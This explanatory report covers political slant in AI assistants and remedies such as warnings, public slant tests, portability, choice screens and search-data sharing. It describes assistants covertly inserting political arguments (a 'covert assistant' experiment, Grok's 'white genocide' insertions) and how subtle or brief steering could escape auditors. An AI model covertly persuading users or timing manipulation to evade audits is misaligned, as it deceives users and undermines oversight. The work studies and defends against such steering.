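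Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a larger effect than the partisan warning's from a warning that accused nobody in particular. It explained that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut persuasion by 48%. Revealing which side the model would argue made no significant difference. These warnings had no significant effect on general trust in AI, whereas the partisan warning slightly lowered it.

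Both teams showed the warning just before the conversation. A news story that a user had read months earlier would probably do less. Even the more effective warning left about half the persuasion intact.

Noticing a bias without being warned about it may offer less protection. Researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a liberal, a conservative or an unmodified version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties moved towards the bias of the version they used. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises this research as finding that recognising the bias did little to reduce its effect.

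### Crude steering and what auditors could miss

The best-known cases of apparent steering were easy to spot. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, a problem that was obvious without a statistical test. Outsiders also quickly noticed xAI's July changes to Grok's instructions and the model's searches for Elon Musk's posts.

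Grok was unusually open to scrutiny because many of its answers appear publicly on the social network X, where anyone can copy and mock them, while most people talk to assistants in private. The known incidents are also a biased sample, since crude steering is easier to catch. They show that outsiders can expose a blatant change quickly, but they reveal little about how often providers make subtle ones.

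A subtler provider could keep every fact correct and change only the values its answers appeal to. Wise and colleagues had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. One favoured cuts and stressed other uses for the money, such as schools and health care, another argued for higher spending, and the third was neutral. All three drew on the same budget facts, and a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct in any of the conversations. People's preferences moved in the direction of the framing, though some people pushed back, including about a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts.

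An auditor who compares many answers has a better chance of noticing. Velez's covert assistant raised basic income in 11% of conversations where its users had given it an opening. An auditor who started 20 such conversations would have a 90% chance of seeing this at least once. One mention proves little, but a difference across many conversations would be hard to dismiss. Over the eight weeks, the covert assistant argued its assigned side about 1.2 times per person, compared with 0.01 times for the ordinary one.

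An audit works only if it tests the right subject in the right way. The covert assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an audit that averaged over all users might find only a slight lean. The auditor would have to pose as people with different opinions and also count how often the subject came up.

Small changes of emphasis are harder still to detect. Suppose an assistant opens 50% of its answers on tax with a left-wing argument, and its provider quietly raises that to 55%. An auditor would need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No ordinary user could run that test, but a researcher with a modest budget could.

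Sound analysis of chatbots' answers also takes time. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers who studied answers about the 2026 elections were still developing their statistical methods and said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. A provider that steered only users in a few close districts, and only in the last week of a campaign, could restore the old instructions before anyone had finished such an analysis. But it would reach few of those users in that time if it relied on covert mentions. After a week of Velez's experiment, only about a fifth of the covert group had encountered basic income.

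## Measures that would make competition a stronger check

Competition does little about a model's political slant when users can't see the slant, can't easily switch to another model, or can compare the model only with similar ones. Each of these problems has a proposed remedy. But the authorities that have acted so far mostly wanted to protect rival firms rather than voters, so the measures closest to taking effect change market shares. Most of the measures aimed at slant itself are not backed by law.

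### Taking one's memory to another assistant

If people could move their stored memories and past conversations to a rival provider, switching would be easier and competition would be a stronger check on developers. In the earlier open-weight example, if portability reduced the trouble of switching from $2 to 50 cents, the user would put up with a slant that bothered her by up to $3.50 a month instead of $5.

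Phone number portability is the best-known precedent for letting people move their data from one AI assistant to another. In 1993 American regulators let businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI responded by lowering their prices. A phone number works equally well on every network, but one assistant's notes about a person may be of little use to another.

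Anthropic already lets people import memories from rivals. EU data protection law gives people a right to take away personal data they have provided, but regulators interpret this as excluding what a company has inferred about them, which may be the most useful part of a memory. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, has stronger portability rules, but its first review, in April 2026, did not add generative AI to the list of services the law covers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The research group ICLE notes that the law covers a standalone AI app only if it fits an existing category, such as search engines or virtual assistants. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the European Commission to designate the dominant assistants as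 virtual assistants immediately. In June the large companies were giving the Commission user figures for their assistants, which could lead to such a designation, as Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*.

The main risk is to privacy, since a file with years of someone's conversations would be valuable to a thief, and a dishonest app could get hold of it by offering to import it.

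Portability also affects how users compare assistants' politics. If a conservative user transfers her old assistant's memory to a new one, the new assistant should no longer seem more left-wing merely because the old one had adapted to her. But both assistants will then adapt to the same politics, so the second becomes less useful for correcting the first. She would do best to transfer non-political notes, such as those about her job and recipes, and ask political questions with memory turned off.

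### Choice screens and limits on paid defaults

A choice screen makes people pick a provider from a list when they set up a phone or browser, instead of accepting the one already installed. It is meant for people who use a provider only because it was the default, such as those who use Gemini because it came with Android. In the search experiment described earlier, only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing when they had to choose, so there is little reason to expect choice screens to change much. The evidence from Europe is not much more encouraging. The DMA has brought in choice screens for browsers and search engines, and the European Commission (2026) says people increasingly choose alternatives as their defaults, but Google still has more than 90% of the EU search market, according to a PPC Land report citing the Commission's guidance.

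Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search through exclusive distribution deals. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he rejected compulsory choice screens, the sale of the Chrome browser and a complete ban on payments for defaults. He rejected the ban because it would hurt third parties. Under the court's *Final Judgment* (2025), Google can still pay Apple to make Gemini the default assistant on iPhones, but any such deal must expire after a year and leave Apple free to promote Gemini's rivals. Google also cannot require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store.

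OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore bid for the same position every year, though Google can usually afford to bid more. The states that sued want the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default, because otherwise it stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The federal government is also challenging the payments, as MediaPost reported in *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. The Justice Department and Google asked for oral argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

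A default assistant has less of an advantage if rival apps can do everything it can. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants access to 11 Android functions, including voice activation and actions across apps, on terms comparable to Gemini's, according to BTW Media. Most of the changes are due by August 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) identifies Google's role in running the certification scheme for five features as a likely weakness, because it gives Google back some of the discretion the April draft had removed.

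### Access to search indexes

AI assistants draw on search results to answer questions about recent events, a practice developers call grounding. The law professor Maurice Stucke, in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* (2026), argues that this leaves Google's rivals dependent on Google. Google collects as many queries and clicks in 13 months as Microsoft does in 17.5 years. It could give Gemini better results than it sells to other assistants, charge them more, or refuse to deal with them, as it refused OpenAI's request for a partnership. Google estimated in 2020 that building an equivalent search engine would cost Apple about $20 billion.

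In October 2025 Stucke had three assistants assess a blog post that mentioned the previous month's assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Gemini got it right, while ChatGPT and Claude called the mention an error and assumed Kirk was alive. Google's index may explain less of this difference than Stucke thinks. Any ordinary search engine would have turned up the news, so ChatGPT and Claude had apparently not searched for it.

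Mehta's judgment gives qualified competitors, including AI companies, two kinds of help, which would affect political variety among assistants differently. The first is a list of the pages in Google's index, with the dates Google visited them and a spam score for each. A rival can use this list to find pages and then rank them in its own way. The second is a licence to show Google's ranked results. Google typically supplies only the first ten, so every assistant that relies on them will tend to miss a site that Google puts on its second page. Cheap access to the ranking could therefore make assistants more accurate about the news while making their answers more alike.

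The judgment partly guards against this. In the first year a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its American queries, and the limit falls over five years to push competitors towards independence. But the index data is a one-time snapshot, as Stucke points out, so it soon becomes useless for news. The licence also covers only queries from human users, not "synthetic queries". If an assistant's own searches count as synthetic, the licence would be of little use for grounding its answers.

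None of this had reached competitors by May 2026. Google says that sharing its data would expose trade secrets it could never recover, even if it won its appeal, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share* (2026). Mehta refused to suspend the order, but only because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google has also told the court that the enforcers' plans for carrying out the order go beyond the order's terms.

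Europe has moved faster. A second decision of 16 July requires Google to share anonymised data on rankings, queries and clicks. Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026) confirms that chatbots with search functions are eligible. Google had until November to finalise the dataset. The data should help rivals improve their rankings, though a rival that trains on Google users' clicks may end up ranking pages much as Google does.

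### Merger review that counts voices

American merger review focuses on whether a deal would raise prices or worsen products. A plurality review also covers how many separately controlled voices would remain, so the two can lead to conflicting conclusions. Claude had 14.8% of American visits to assistants and Grok had 2.6%, according to Momentic's October figures. If their developers merged, the concentration index would rise by 2 × 14.8 × 2.6 ≈ 77 points, less than the 100 that the US guidelines treat as significant. Yet one company would then control both Grok, the most politically distinctive of the six models in the Swedish test, and Claude, one of the most typical. A merger of Gemini and Claude would add 488 points but put less variety at risk, because their answers were already so similar to the other models'.

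The UK has had a plurality test for media mergers for over twenty years. A minister can order a review, the media regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) advise, and the minister decides. In 2018 the CMA found that Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox should not take full control of the broadcaster Sky, because his family would gain too much influence over public opinion. Fox offered to sell Sky News to get approval, then lost the bidding for Sky to Comcast. Ofcom looks at where people get news across television, radio, print and the internet, an approach closer to Prat's attention share than to a market share.

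The test can therefore block or change a deal, but like the US merger guidelines, it doesn't apply to a company that grows by attracting users. It was also designed for newspapers and broadcasters. The government extended it to online news in 2025, but an assistant that summarises other people's reporting doesn't fit easily within it. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required EU member states to assess how media mergers, including some that involve online platforms, affect plurality. It doesn't cover growth without a merger either.

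Plurality reviews also give politicians power over media owners. In 2010 Vince Cable, the minister responsible for reviewing an earlier Murdoch bid for Sky, lost that role after telling undercover reporters that he had "declared war" on Murdoch. An AI developer that needed a minister's approval for a merger would have good reason to check what its assistant said about the government.

### Regular public tests of slant

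Regular public tests would address the most basic weakness, which is that users rarely notice a slant. To make the tests useful, testers would put the same questions to the consumer version of every large assistant, pose as users with different politics, and report refusals separately. They would also keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train for them, and run the tests often during a campaign.

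Detecting a small shift of emphasis would take 1,600 answers per issue from each assistant in each round of testing. A round covering 20 issues and six assistants would therefore take 192,000 answers, which would cost under $10,000 to collect at an assumed five cents each. Paying enough people of different politics to judge the answers would cost far more.

Public audits have changed AI products before. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three companies' systems for guessing a person's sex from a photograph did much worse on darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the companies' systems that year, error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 22% and 31% for the same group. Political slant differs from these errors because people disagree about what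 a correct answer is, and some customers want the slant.

Researchers have published several comparisons of political slant in AI assistants, but no government seems to run a regular public test of the main ones. A government that ran one would be tempted to use it to put political pressure on AI companies, as Missouri's letters to four of them suggest. It might therefore be safer for a university or a group of news organisations with mixed politics to run the test.

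### A choice screen and a slant test compared

Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants A, B, C and D have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of users, and that all lean the same way, by 10, 9, 11 and 10 points on some scale. The average user gets

$$0.6\times10+0.2\times9+0.1\times11+0.1\times10=9.9$$

points of slant. The table compares an improbably successful choice screen, which spreads users evenly, with a published test.

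| | A's share | Concentration index | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 60% | 4,200 | 9.9 |
| Choice screen | 25% | 2,500 | 10.0 |
| Slant test, nobody reacts | 60% | 4,200 | 9.9 |
| D cuts its slant to 2 and attracts a fifth of its rivals' users | 48% | 3,408 | 7.7 |
| A then halves its slant | 48% | 3,408 | 5.3 |

The choice screen cuts concentration by two-fifths but exposes the average user to slightly more slant, because every option on the list leans the same way. It is still worth having as a safeguard against A's owner deliberately steering users one day, since that owner would reach 25% of users instead of 60%.

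The test helps only if someone acts on it. Users switching providers can't do much on its own in this market, because the average slant would be 9 even if everyone moved to B, the least slanted. The big improvement comes when D becomes more balanced to win users and A responds. Once D has changed, a choice screen that displayed the test scores might also help people find it.

Journalists could make the bias test useful by reporting its results, even if no users switched providers and no provider changed its assistant, because warnings about bias make an assistant less persuasive. The test could also backfire, because people who like having their views confirmed could use the scores to find an assistant that shares their political leanings.

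### Several models' answers side by side

Very few people put the same political question to two assistants. An interface that showed them both answers could therefore do more to correct for one developer's influence than any change in market shares. LMArena, a site for ranking models, already shows visitors two anonymous answers and lets them pick the better one, but people go there to compare models. No large provider has an obvious reason to put a competitor's answer beside its own, and no law seems to require it.

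Politics, public policy and social issues make up only 5.75% of American conversations with Claude, so running just those through a second model would add about 6% to the computing cost, if they are no longer than other conversations. Running every conversation through two models would roughly double the cost.

Which models an interface includes matters more than how many, since a reader who saw five matching answers from similar models would probably feel more certain than she should. The interface's operator would choose the models and might also summarize their answers, so the operator's own slant would need checking too.

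Ghosh and colleagues propose a cheaper design in which several personas with different views, usually played by the same model, answer at the same time. This might get users to think harder than a single confident answer does. But one developer would control every persona and could give weaker arguments to the side it disliked. Ghosh and colleagues note that researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated scores or expert ratings, not with ordinary users.

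### Whether antitrust law should protect political variety

Stucke thinks antitrust law should protect the marketplace of ideas as well as prices, and notes that officials in both American parties increasingly agree. His strongest complaint about Mehta's remedies is that a newspaper can still keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries only by leaving Google's search results altogether, which few can afford. The enforcers asked that publishers be allowed to refuse each use separately, but Mehta declined, partly because no publisher had testified. Stucke expects more news outlets to cut back or close as they lose readers, a danger Zhang also acknowledges.

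However, Stucke doesn't believe more competitors would be enough. Companies that make their money from targeted advertising compete for attention, and he cites an experiment in which people spent about 9% less time on Facebook when researchers hid toxic posts from them. A new rival with the same business model would have the same incentive to show such posts. He would therefore start with privacy rules that limit targeted advertising, then have the states pass laws modelled on the DMA and on two bills that stalled in Congress, one of which could stop Google from owning both the leading search engine and an assistant that depends on it. His evidence comes from social media, though, and an assistant may hold attention more through flattery than outrage.

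Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* takes the opposite view, arguing that AI was disrupting Google's business before any judge had decided on a remedy. Claude's rapid growth gives this some support, since it came before the new American or European rules could have helped much. Zhang similarly argues for relying on competition among all sources of information.

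Sceptics of regulation can also argue that officials who regulate the variety of views will favour views they share, and one of Stucke's footnotes gives an example. In February 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, sent Apple's chief executive a warning letter about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones.

That is a serious objection to official slant tests and plurality reviews, but a much weaker one to rules on defaults, portability and search data, because enforcing those rules doesn't require anyone to read a political answer. Waiting also has a downside. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, points out that European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying, largely without success, to discipline Google in search, and concludes that it is far better to stop market power from forming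 in AI. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that judges in two separate cases found that Google had broken the law, but neither broke up the company.

A third group of measures would impose duties on every provider, however competitive the market is. Six rivals with the same political lean could pass every test of market concentration, and so could a company that covertly inserts political arguments into conversations about money. The duties could require providers to publish their system prompts with a record of changes, and forbid them from giving an assistant hidden instructions to persuade.

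These two duties avoid the usual objection that somebody would have to define neutrality. A ban on hidden persuasion would have covered the instruction in Velez's experiment without anyone deciding whether basic income is a good idea. Such duties would do little about a slant that came from training data, and American speech law might limit them. They would also need enforcement, because a company could publish one prompt and use another. Rivals and journalists could help catch that by testing whether the assistant's behavior matches its published prompt.
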